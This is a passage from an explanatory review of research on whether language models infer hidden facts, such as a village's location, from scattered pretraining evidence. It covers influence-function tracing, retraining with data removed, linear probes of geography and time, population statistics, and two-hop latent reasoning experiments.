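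The researchers then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question. For the smaller model, they found answers to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, they found answers to 30% of the factual questions and none of the reasoning questions. They counted a reasoning answer as found even if its steps were in separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another. When they searched part of the sample, they did find such steps in documents outside the top 500 for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

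Documents that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others too, while most factual questions had their own sets of documents. Control questions that looked similar to the slope questions but needed no reasoning mostly lacked this overlap. For the larger model, the top 100 documents for each of the 20 slope questions included pages showing how to calculate a slope, in code or as a formula. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures they could apply to new numbers. They acknowledge that the models may instead have relied on rare documents outside the sample, but think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

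Many of the influential pages explicitly explained how to calculate a slope, so the model had no need to piece the method together from hints, and this result is not evidence that models infer hidden variables. The equivalent for the village would be general knowledge about how fast mountain buses travel, which helps to locate every village on a bus route. By contrast, the timetable, the blog, the storm report and the price list should each make the right position for this village more likely, and help much less with questions about other villages.

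How widely influence is spread across documents is a poor guide to whether a model inferred an answer. For the 35-billion-parameter model, Ruis and colleagues found that the top documents held a larger share of the positive influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. They say this may be noise, and that one might expect a few documents to dominate for factual questions instead. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it. If so, a fact that hundreds of pages state outright would also have widely spread influence.

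The factual questions with no answer in the top 500 cannot be counted as inferences either, because the sample covered only part of the corpus and the researchers chose questions so that each model got half of them wrong.

### Influential documents that don't state the answer

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, avoided the sampling problem by scoring an entire corpus. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and compressed each passage's gradient to about 65,000 numbers to make storing all the gradients possible. They traced about 5,400 facts with their method, TrackStar, and with a keyword search.

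The keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, placing at least one in the top ten for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. To see which passages affected the model more, the researchers trained the finished model for one extra step on each and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. TrackStar's passages raised that probability more than two and a half times as much as those from the keyword search. So the passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most increase the model's chance of producing it.

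Some of the influential passages supported the answer without stating it. For the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a sensible answer. Other passages suggested that the model had guessed. It correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model falls back on associations between names and nationalities. A model can therefore also get an unstated answer right by guessing. It might guess the village's language and region from the village's name, even if it had learned nothing from the timetable.

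A low score doesn't show that a document had no effect. The model may have learned a common fact early in training, so by the end another copy would barely change the weights. A page that stated the village's coordinates could rank low for the same reason.

Later tests of these methods have given mixed results. *DATE-LM* (2025) changed the labels in its data consistently, so that matching words no longer identified the source, and found that influence-based methods then traced facts better than text search. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions did poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to the approximations, uncertainty over whether fine-tuning has converged, and the fact that a change in the weights need not produce a matching change in behaviour.

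### Removing the evidence and training again

The most direct test is to remove the suspected source from the training data and train another model. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) used this test to study translation in PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. PaLM could translate between languages although its developers had not deliberately included translations in its training data. It might have inferred how the languages correspond from separate texts in each.

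The researchers first searched PaLM's 780 billion training tokens for passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages, then matched sentences within those passages that had nearly the same meaning. About 1.4% of the training passages were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one sentence with its translation. They found more than 30 million translated pairs, with thousands even for the rarest languages. These figures are lower bounds, because the search covered only pairs that included English and could not detect translations shorter than a sentence.

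They then trained smaller models with and without the translations, which made up about 0.5% of the training examples. They measured quality in BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely the output matches a human translation. When translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, a model with 1 billion parameters scored 12.5 if trained with the translations and 5.1 if trained without them. With five examples in the prompt, the scores were 14.8 and 8.9. A model with 8 billion parameters typically scored only 2 to 3 points lower without the translations.

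Much of the smaller model's ability therefore came from translations included unintentionally. The larger model's results are harder to interpret. It scored 24.0 with the translations and 22.2 without them, while a version trained only on text classified as English scored 17.3. Briakou and colleagues think larger models may be better at exploiting similarities between related languages, or at learning from the few translations that the filter missed. The same difficulty arises with corpora restricted to text from before a certain date, because they often contain a small amount of text written after it.

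Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, applied the same approach to individual facts. They trained a model similar to GPT-2 on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts. Each fact linked two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, that appeared together at least ten times in the corpus. They counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the right answer above all the other options in three different wordings. The model met this standard for 20.5% of the facts. They then deleted every sentence they could find that contained both names of a learned fact, as well as sentences with only one of the names, unless that name was very common. They trained a second model on the remaining text.

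The second model failed on 261 of the roughly 660 facts the first had learned, or about 40%. Accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points because the second model also got about 160 facts right that the first had got wrong. The researchers suspect that the deletions had removed some competing wrong answers. For example, removing Warsaw from the corpus could make the model more likely to name Prague as the Czech capital.

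That leaves about 400 facts that the second model still answered correctly. Some may be inferences from indirect evidence. Others are probably guesses from names, or facts stated in sentences the filter missed because they used an unfamiliar form of a name. The experiment can't show how many belong to each group. As a related precaution, researchers who study two-hop questions exclude pairs of names that appear together in the corpus.

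The deletions also provided a test of influence functions. The deleted sentences must have mattered for the facts that the second model had lost, so a good method should rank them highly. But at most 26% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained both names, and at most 35% did in a similar test on another corpus. With one of the methods, about two thirds of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the names.

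These rankings used the difference between a sentence's influence on the right answer and on a wrong one. This subtraction is important for implicit evidence. In the earlier company example, the first document raises the probability of 125 cities at once, so a high score for the true city alone would mean little.

Even so, Sindlinger and colleagues chose facts that seemed likely to depend on particular sentences, because their test cannot isolate knowledge that emerges from many sentences together. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether influence functions would work for the village. The best sign that influence functions can find indirect evidence comes from grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues report that in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, removing the most influential sentences that lacked the construction under study lowered accuracy more than removing the same number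 of random sentences.

### During training or when someone asks?

Even a perfect tracing method would not show when the inference happened. Removing the timetable would worsen the model's estimate of the village's position whether the model combined the clues during training or when asked. To tell the two apart, researchers need to test the model itself.

Requiring an immediate answer prevents the model from reasoning in writing, but not within the forward pass. Researchers could test for reasoning in the forward pass by adapting the comparison from Locations, where a model with the training examples only in its prompt could not identify the cities. They could put four similar pages about an invented village in the prompt and ask for its position, again without written reasoning. If the model can locate the real village but not the invented one, it probably didn't work out the real position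 during the forward pass. If it can locate both, the test is inconclusive. The comparison is fair only if the pages about the invented village are as informative as the real ones, and researchers can't be sure of this because they may not have found all the real ones.

Researchers could also use a linear probe, a simple regression that predicts the position from the model's internal activations. If a probe fitted to other villages could predict this village's position as soon as its name appeared in a sentence about something else, that would suggest the position was already stored. But the model might have combined the facts in its first few layers, or the regression might be doing some of the combining.

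An intervention would give clearer evidence. Suppose researchers could change the stored journey time from fifty minutes to ten without altering the other weights. A model that works out the position when asked should now place the village closer to the station, whereas a model that inferred the position during training should give the same answer as before. In practice, editing the journey time might also change the position, particularly if the model derives one from the other.

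None of these tests can rule out that the corpus stated the village's position. For a real village, a string search can exclude particular wordings, and retraining without the statements that a filter catches can show whether the model still gives the answer. Influence scores can suggest which documents to remove, but they can't rule out a direct statement by themselves. An invented village would solve this problem, much as the invented codes did in Locations, and researchers could decide which clues to insert and how often.

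## Places, frequencies and traits learned from scattered mentions

No one has yet run the invented-village experiment, so most of the evidence comes from real places, populations and people. A town's location affects what people write about its football, weather and house prices. Similarly, how common diabetes is in a country affects what people write about that country, and the language a novelist grew up speaking affects what they write about the novelist. Each of these facts can be a hidden variable, and together they are the closest natural equivalent of the coded cities in Locations.

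### Reading a map from a model's activations

As a model processes a place name, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, the activations. To fit a linear probe, researchers record these numbers for many places with known coordinates, then look for one weighted sum that gives the latitude and another that gives the longitude. If $A$ is a table with a row of activations for each place and $Y$ holds the true coordinates, the weights are

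$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W}\; \lVert Y - AW\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual places. The researchers then test the probe on places left out of the fitting. The usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that gives the average coordinates for every place scores 0.

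The best-known experiment of this kind, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), used Llama-2, Meta's family of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the smaller Pythia models. The main dataset contained 39,585 places around the world, including cities, lakes and buildings. On the largest Llama-2 model, the probe predicted location with an $R^2$ of 0.91 for the world, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.36 for places in New York City. A similar probe predicted the year in which historical figures died, with an $R^2$ of 0.84. Larger models did better, and Llama-2 did much better than Pythia, probably because its training corpus was almost seven times as large.

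The low score for New York is the most relevant to the village. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected it, because most of the New York entries were obscure schools, bridges and housing blocks. Their world dataset left out any place whose Wikipedia article had fewer than 5,000 views in three years, so it probably contained few small villages.

Gurnee and Tegmark also worried that the map might exist only in the probe. If a model had a separate feature for each country and no other geographical information, the probe could still produce a respectable map by assigning the latitude of central Peru to the Peru feature, and likewise for every other country. To check this, they fitted probes with one whole country left out. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true position than it put the place itself. For the largest model, this share rose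 from 7% to 16% when the place's country was left out, compared with 50% for random guessing. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. They call this weak evidence for a real map, and concede that features for regions larger or smaller than countries could produce the same result.

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, recovered geographic and chronological order without fitting a probe, using simple projections of the vectors that embedding models output for a text. This makes it less likely that the geometry found in probing studies comes entirely from the probes, although ordering places is easier than giving their coordinates.

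Even if the map is real, the model may have learned it from text that states the coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark took the places in their world dataset from a database built on Wikipedia, whose articles often give coordinates, so their probes can't separate inferred positions from stated ones.

### How much geography simple word statistics contain

Newspapers contain information about where cities are, even though they rarely print latitudes. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) tried to reconstruct a map of 50 large American cities from three newspapers, using samples of 3 to 5 million words. They used latent semantic analysis, which counts which words occur in which paragraphs and compresses the counts to 300 numbers per word. Two cities get similar numbers if they appear in similar contexts, even if no paragraph mentions both. Louwerse and Zwaan then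 arranged the cities on a plane so that cities with similar numbers were close together.

The correlation between this plane and the real map ranged from 0.28 to 0.53, depending on the newspaper. Counting how often two cities appeared within a few words of each other in a trillion-word web corpus gave 0.32. These maps are crude, and the method can't distinguish north from south, since a mirror image fits the similarities equally well. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet, the average positions they marked correlated at about 0.8 with the true latitudes and longitudes.

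Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2021) confirmed in *Reconstructing Maps from Text* that such maps depend on which words occur together. When they controlled co-occurrence experimentally, standard models of this type could no longer reproduce a map.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran the simpler methods on the same places used to test the language models. He used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. For each place, he averaged the vectors of the words in its name. He also tried static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, so that a town had its own vector even if it shared its name with a person. The following results are for the 5,984 test places that have an article vector.

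| What the probe reads | $R^2$ (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Static vectors for Wikipedia articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

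The language models did better than the word vectors, but mostly at putting places in the right country. A predictor that is given each place's country and always answers with that country's average position has an $R^2$ of at least 0.96, higher than any of the models. A model could therefore reach an $R^2$ of 0.9 without locating places within their countries. The median error was 758 kilometres, even for places famous enough to be in the dataset, and an error that large would often put the village in another country.

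Barenholtz also looked for the words that explained the static vectors' success. Places further east had vectors closer to British spellings such as "organising", and places further west had vectors closer to the names of American universities. The spelling of "organising" therefore carries information about longitude, even though it isn't a map. When he left out a whole continent, every method did worse than predicting that continent's average position.

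Llama-2 also had some information about where places are within a country. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear formula could predict from the country, a new probe still ordered places within countries, with correlations of about 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what the static word vectors could predict lowered these correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. So some of this information went beyond simple word associations, although the model could have learned it from stated facts, such as the name of a place's province.

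### Why compressing word counts can recover a hidden variable

Even if the model has only summarised word counts, a good enough summary may contain the hidden variable, so the model may still have inferred it. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how this happens.

The simplest case is the time of year. Suppose each seasonal word $i$ has a favourite date $t_i$, so that "ski" is most common in winter and "beach" in summer. At time $t$ the word's probability is $P(i)\,[1+g(t-t_i)]$, where the function $g$ peaks at zero and averages zero over the year. If words depend on one another only through the season, averaging over the year gives the probability that two of them occur together:

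$$P(i,j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,\big[\,1 + K(t_i - t_j)\,\big].$$

The function $K$ depends only on how far apart the two dates are. The date $t$ no longer appears in the formula, and no text needs to mention it, but it still produces a regular pattern in the counts.

A word-embedding model learns a short vector for each word by compressing a table of these co-occurrences. Karkada and colleagues proved that when the pattern is this regular, the main directions of variation among the vectors are waves. The two slowest waves, a sine and a cosine with a period of one year, arrange the months in a circle. For places, the main directions vary slowly across the map, and a linear probe can combine them into coordinates. The researchers found matching shapes for months, historical years and American states, both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models.

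In their most relevant experiment, they took word co-occurrence counts from English Wikipedia and removed the direct evidence by deleting every co-occurrence of two months, as in "between March and April". Vectors built from the remaining counts still put the months in a circle in the right order. (They left out May because it is also a verb.) A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The order survives the deletion because pairs of months fill only 144 cells of the table, while thousands of cells for other words carry the same seasonal signal.

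This is a real case of recovering an unstated variable from scattered evidence, but it concerns word embeddings, and the proofs don't cover the training of a large language model. The months may also be easier to learn than almost anything else, because each month's name is very common and a large part of the vocabulary depends on the season. The village's position affects only a few dozen pages, so most of the cells in its row of the table would be empty or rest on a single mention. In the newspaper maps, too, the least mentioned cities were placed least accurately. For the *New York Times*, the correlation with the real map was 0.24 for the 33 least mentioned cities and 0.59 for the seven most mentioned.

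Precise locations are also hard to recover. In the idealised case that Karkada and colleagues analyse, the bound on the squared error of a two-dimensional map shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{r}$, where $r$ is the number of waves the probe can use. Halving the bound takes four times as many waves, and each wave accounts for less of the co-occurrence pattern than the last. This fits the results for Llama-2, which showed a coarse map clearly but not the detail within countries. A model could use a general map of this kind to work out which part of the continent the village is in, but to place it within a few kilometres, the model would probably need to have combined the timetable, the storm report and the other clues specific to the village.

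### Whether the model can use its map

A probe can find information that the model never uses. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a probe of a transformer with internal features for Manhattan's street intersections predicted the coordinates of unseen intersections with an $R^2$ of 0.988. The same probe scored about 0.5 on an untrained network of the same design, so even random weights preserved some geography. The paper states that it does not show the model using these coordinates, although it does give causal evidence that the model uses other spatial information, the direction of the destination.

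Researchers test whether a model uses the information in its activations by changing them and observing the output. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed the neuron at different values, the model's prediction of the decade in which a work appeared changed. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a similar experiment on places, in which Chen and colleagues pushed the activations for a city away from the position that a probe assigned to it. The models then became much worse at naming the city's country.

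These experiments show that models use some of the information the probe detects. However, a model needs only a feature for the country to name it, and Barenholtz's results suggest that the probe mostly detects such features. Chen and colleagues also intervened only along directions that match real geography, so it is unclear how specific the damage was. A better test would shift the model's representation of a city's location by 100 kilometres within its country and check whether its answers about driving times and nearby rivers changed accordingly.

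In spatial reasoning tasks, *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found that probes could only partly recover the relevant spatial variables, with an $R^2$ of at most 0.4. Altering the activations shifted the models' answers towards a different route, but the representations were fragile and did not carry over between tasks. The paper calls them "weakly integrated into decision-making".

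A probe doesn't meet the standard of Locations, because the researcher supplies the coordinates and doesn't ask the model a new kind of question. Locations suggests that a model can use the geography it learned in pretraining, since GPT-3.5 could link the codes to real cities, but many of the distances between those cities also appear explicitly on the web. It would be useful to follow a model through pretraining and see when separate regional features join into a single map, as Gurnee and Tegmark suggest, and whether its answers to new questions improve at the same time.

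### Do models absorb how common things are?

Frequencies seem easier to learn than positions. If enough people write about their diabetes, degrees and debts, a model might learn how common each of these is without reading any statistical tables. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested this against ten large datasets on the US population, including the census bureau's American Community Survey, several health surveys, a survey of household finances, and official figures on degrees, occupations and arrests. They set 75 tasks that related an outcome to one trait, such as marijuana use by age, and 94 that related a yes-or-no outcome to between two and five traits at once.

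The researchers estimated the model's beliefs about probabilities in two ways. First, they asked "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" with "yes" and "no" as lettered options, and divided the probability the model gave to the "yes" letter by the total for both letters. If it gave 0.01 to "yes" and 0.03 to "no", the estimate was 25%. They averaged over different orders of the options because models can favour a particular letter. Second, they asked the model for the probability directly and offered 22 options, such as "0%–5%".

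To score a task, they added up the absolute differences between the model's distribution $\tilde{P}$ and the true distribution $P$, weighting each group by its share of the population. With $D$ for this total, the score was

$$S = 100 \times \max\!\left(1 - \frac{D(\tilde P, P)}{D(\text{baseline}, P)},\; 0\right).$$

The baseline gives every answer the same probability. For the tasks with several traits, the researchers also tried a baseline that always gives the more common answer with certainty, and used whichever baseline was closer to the truth. This makes it hard to score well on rare outcomes. If 10% of every group has diabetes, a model that answers 15% scores 50, and one that answers 20% scores 0.

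When the researchers used the letter probabilities, the best of the main open models averaged 22 on tasks with one trait and 17 on tasks with several. Asking the models for the probability directly raised these scores to 41 and 33. The open models included Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, with up to 70 billion parameters. On a subset of 63 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models, but still poorly. Giving the true national average for every group would score 46 on that subset, and if 46 were the zero point, all the models would score close to zero. Plečko and colleagues conclude that language models "do not seem to internalize real-world statistics naturally".

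The models did best on arrests, the census survey, degrees and occupations. The researchers doubt that memorisation was important, although the exact figures for three of these four are on official websites. They found no relation between how well a model did on a question and a measure of how familiar the question was.

The low scores may also come from bias in the text. A model learns from what people write, and people write far more about some groups and events than others. Few people mention that they don't have diabetes, for example. In Louwerse and Zwaan's sample of the *New York Times*, Boston appeared almost five times as often as Houston, though Houston had nearly three times as many inhabitants. Even a perfect summary of the newspaper would give the wrong idea of the cities' relative size unless it corrected for where the newspaper's reporters and readers live. The Memphis students'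 estimates of city populations seem to have had a similar bias. They matched the newspapers' mention counts better than the census, and they gave Las Vegas almost six times its listed population. To infer a frequency from text, a model also has to infer the bias in who writes about it. The benchmark scores don't show whether the models failed to aggregate the mentions or aggregated them accurately and inherited their bias.

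### How the question changes the verdict

Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, such as smoking, lung cancer and chest X-ray results, with arrows showing which depend on which. Each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. The researchers took 80 published networks from fields including medicine, engineering and finance, removed the probabilities and asked language models to fill them in. They measured the error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra code length needed to store outcomes using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones.

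GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 all had a lower median error than a table of equal probabilities. When the researchers replaced the variable names with unrelated ones, the models did only slightly better than random numbers, so their answers depended on the subject. Asking about each possible outcome separately and then scaling the answers to add up to 100% usually worked best. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts.

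Nafar and colleagues also combined the estimates with real counts, treating each estimate as a certain number of extra observations. GPT-4o's estimates with 3 samples gave a lower error than 30 samples alone.

But the results were worse than random when the researchers used the probabilities that a model gave to words such as "True" and "False", as Plečko and colleagues did with lettered options. Both studies found that models do much better when they have to state a number. This is probably because the probability of the word "no" reflects how one would answer the question, not how many people the answer is true of. Most sixteen-year-olds have never used marijuana, so it is sensible to answer "no" almost every time, but a model that does this scores poorly as an estimator.

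The two sets of results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Nafar and colleagues used equal probabilities as their baseline, and the models in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* also beat that baseline, since their average scores were above zero. Those models appeared to lack this knowledge when they were compared with the true national average. Nafar and colleagues' more favourable results also came from larger models than most of those in the benchmark, and neither study covers the far stronger models of late 2026.

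A model asked for a number might work it out in writing, which would be answer-time inference. But Nafar and colleagues found that asking for only the number made no difference to the overall results. The models may have stored rough frequencies or combined related facts in the forward pass. The answers may also have been in the training data, which the researchers could not rule out because the networks were public. Medical reviews and government websites state many similar figures, so neither study can show that a model built its estimate from individual mentions.

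### Facts that support new learning

The same question arises in a simpler form for traits of individual people. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, imagine a writer called Mary. The pretraining corpus contains the facts that she grew up in France, attended French schools, wrote her books in French and worked for French-speaking institutions, but it doesn't contain her native language. A good model should assume that it is French. Each fact makes this more likely without guaranteeing it, so Mary's native language is a hidden variable and the facts are implicit evidence for it.

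Mehri and Schütze asked which of a model's facts can support such inferences. They call a fact active if the model can generalise from it in a given task, and inert if the model can only recall it. They hypothesised that active facts are those a linear probe can easily decode from the model's activations.

To test this, the researchers invented facts that build on one a pretrained model can already supply, the continent a place is in. They assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia, and fine-tuned the model on the animals of some places without mentioning continents. The training sentences, such as "The emblem of Italy shows the crab", came from an imaginary novel so that they didn't contradict anything real. The researchers then tested whether a model that had learned to match Paris with the crab would also choose the crab for Munich, which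 never appeared with an animal in training. It can do so reliably only by drawing on what Paris and Munich have in common.

They repeated this for 70 relations, including the headquarters of companies and, for a set of 300 towns, the region and the approximate latitude, elevation and population. The 11 open models had 2 to 27 billion parameters. For each relation, the researchers measured three things:

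- *Pre-linearity* is how accurately a linear probe can read the original answer, such as the continent, from the activations for the name before fine-tuning. The researchers reduced the activations to 16 numbers first, tested the probe only on names it had not seen, and subtracted the score for always giving the most common answer.
- *Recall* is how often the pretrained model itself chooses the original answer correctly.
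- *Generalisation* is how often the fine-tuned model chooses the right animal for names left out of the fine-tuning, in a sentence with new wording.

Every model learned the training examples perfectly after seeing each one 80 times in four wordings, but how well it generalised depended strongly on the relation. Within each model, pre-linearity correlated with generalisation across the 70 relations at 0.87 to 0.92. Recall was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74, which fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 after controlling for pre-linearity. So a model can state a fact correctly and still fail to use it when learning something new.

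Other explanations accounted for only part of the result. Relations are easier when they have few possible answers, many training examples, or names that are common in pretraining text. The researchers estimated how common the names were from their counts in Dolma, an open corpus. After they controlled for all three factors and recall together, the correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82. In one small model, they also replaced the animals with words from 13 other categories, such as artefacts, and reassigned the animals at random in repeated runs. The correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93.

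The mistakes also suggest that fine-tuning builds on the information the probe detects, though most of the errors have some other cause. If a fine-tuned model assigns the zebra to Munich, it has in effect placed Munich in Asia. The probe's top three answers for a name accounted for 21.5% of such errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among the names. The pretrained model's own top three answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

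For the village, this suggests that how a model stores the village's region affects what it can learn from later pages. If the region is easy to read from the activations for the village's name, a later page about an emblem or dialect word common to that region might also improve the model's predictions about the village. If it is not, the model might name the region correctly when asked but gain nothing from the new page. This extrapolates from an experiment that repeated each fact many times in a narrow fine-tuning set. The evidence is also a correlation across relations, as the researchers did not make a relation easier to read and then check whether generalisation improved.

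The experiment also doesn't show that the models inferred anything during pretraining. Many web pages state that Munich is in Germany and that Germany is in Europe, and the models learned the new facts about animals after pretraining. Mary's case is harder because her native language is never stated, and the model has to combine several facts about her, none of them conclusive. Mehri and Schütze use her to explain the idea, but none of their 70 relations tests whether a pretrained model would infer her native language by itself.

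## Combining facts that come from different documents

To infer Mary's native language, a model has to weigh several facts that each leave some doubt. Drawing a conclusion that follows with certainty from two facts is simpler. Suppose one web page names the railway station nearest to the village, and another page, which never mentions the village, gives the province that the station is in. A model that has learned both facts has enough information to answer the two-hop question "Which province is the village's nearest station in?" Such questions test whether a model can combine facts it learned from separate documents.

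Two-hop questions are weaker evidence than the coded cities in Locations. The answer follows by deduction, so there is nothing to estimate, and the model may combine the facts only when asked. Training also does less to encourage combining them in advance, because linking the village to the province makes neither of these two pages easier to predict, while a single estimate of the village's position would make many pages slightly easier. A model could therefore fail every two-hop question and still learn hidden variables during training.

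The results are more informative about inference at answer time. If a model can't chain even two stored facts in one forward pass, it probably can't work out a position from a timetable, a storm report and a price list in one pass either. If it still gives a correct position that no document stated, that position more likely formed during training.

### Questions without shortcuts

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without combining the two facts. For example, when asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, it may say the United States because that country often appears near her name, or because it is a common answer to questions about countries. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test designed to remove both shortcuts.

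They built questions from pairs of facts in Wikidata, a public database, and searched 4.8 billion documents from six open training corpora. They dropped a question if any form of the name in it appeared in the same document as any form of the answer, which left 7,232 questions. They also asked each model the same questions with the name replaced by a phrase such as "the person", and excluded any that the model still got right. Finally, they excluded answers in which the model wrote out the linking fact first.

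Models scored about three times as high on a comparison set that Yang and colleagues built without these precautions. In an older set of two-hop questions about celebrities, the name and the answer appeared together in at least one document in 85% of cases.

The score is the share of two-hop questions a model answers correctly, among those where it knows both single facts. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o scored 7.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 8.4%, the best of 41 models. But the scores depended a lot on what linked the two facts. When the link was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, GPT-4o scored 84.5% and Claude 82.6%. When the link was a year, GPT-4o scored 5.7% and Claude 6.7%. About 96% of the questions had a year as the link, so the low averages mostly reflect those, and the high scores for countries rest on at most 166 questions.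 Evans's question about the Nobel laureate of Taylor Swift's birth year is one of the harder questions, since its link is a year.

When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, its overall score rose to 92.8%, so its problem was combining the facts without writing out the steps. Yang and colleagues speculate that models do better with countries because pretraining text more often presents facts about countries together or already combined. In one smaller model, they also found an internal representation of the linking entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year.

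Their most relevant result for pretraining comes from OLMo 7B, an open model whose training data they could check in full and in order. They tested 557 checkpoints saved during its pretraining. For 110 questions, the model could recall both single facts at some point and did not appear to be guessing. It answered 13 of these correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the single facts first. No training sequence contained both the first name and the answer. The successes were few and the model was small, but they show that ordinary pretraining can sometimes enable a model to combine facts from separate documents.

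### What later models can do

Those tests date from 2024, and later models do much better, even when a number links the facts. One such question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Without written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of questions that chained two facts this way and 34% of those that chained three. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. Every model scored at or near chance on questions that chained four facts.

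The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 come from prompts that listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These added numbers carry no information but give the model more computation before it has to answer. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two facts and 18% on three, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%.

Guessing can't account for these scores, because the questions had so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. Memorisation is also unlikely, since few web pages would connect Tesla's age at death with the element radon. However, this argument relies on having chosen unrelated facts, not on a search of the training data like the one Yang and colleagues carried out. Gemini 3 Pro also has no setting that turns off its written reasoning, so some hidden reasoning may have raised its score. Its failure on four-fact questions suggests that this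 didn't happen, because written reasoning makes those questions easy.

Newer models are not always better at this, as Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, but the best scores have risen. The village's clues also need to be combined side by side rather than chained, which seems to be easier. When asked for the sum of six remembered numbers, such as ages at death and atomic numbers, Gemini 3 Pro came within 10 of the right total about 75% of the time, although the totals were typically in the hundreds. A model with this ability might narrow down the village's position in a single forward pass, so a correct position is weaker evidence of training-time inference now than it would have been in 2024.

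### Invented facts that models can't combine

The controlled experiments are much less favourable. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 chains of facts. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 wordings of each fact. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, which asks where a character's spouse was born, and its answer, to encourage the models to learn to combine facts. They then tested the models on the two-hop questions for the other 243 chains.

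The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly and usually answered the two-hop questions when they could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, they did no better than chance. Where the researchers could measure probabilities, the models assigned the right city hardly more probability than a city drawn at random from the other answers.

One possible reason is the order of the layers. A forward pass goes through the layers once, so a model has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace, and it would fail if it had stored the birthplace too early. But random placement should still give the right order about half the time, and the models almost never succeeded. Balesni and colleagues then forced Llama 3 8B to store the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in higher ones, and the model still failed.

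The same model could sometimes combine the facts if both appeared in the same training document or in its prompt. It could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught it that an invented woman's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. No document could have stated the answers to these questions, since the people did not exist. Over 17 sets of such facts, the model answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. It knew about 65% of the real facts, so it combined the facts in roughly a third of the cases where it could have.

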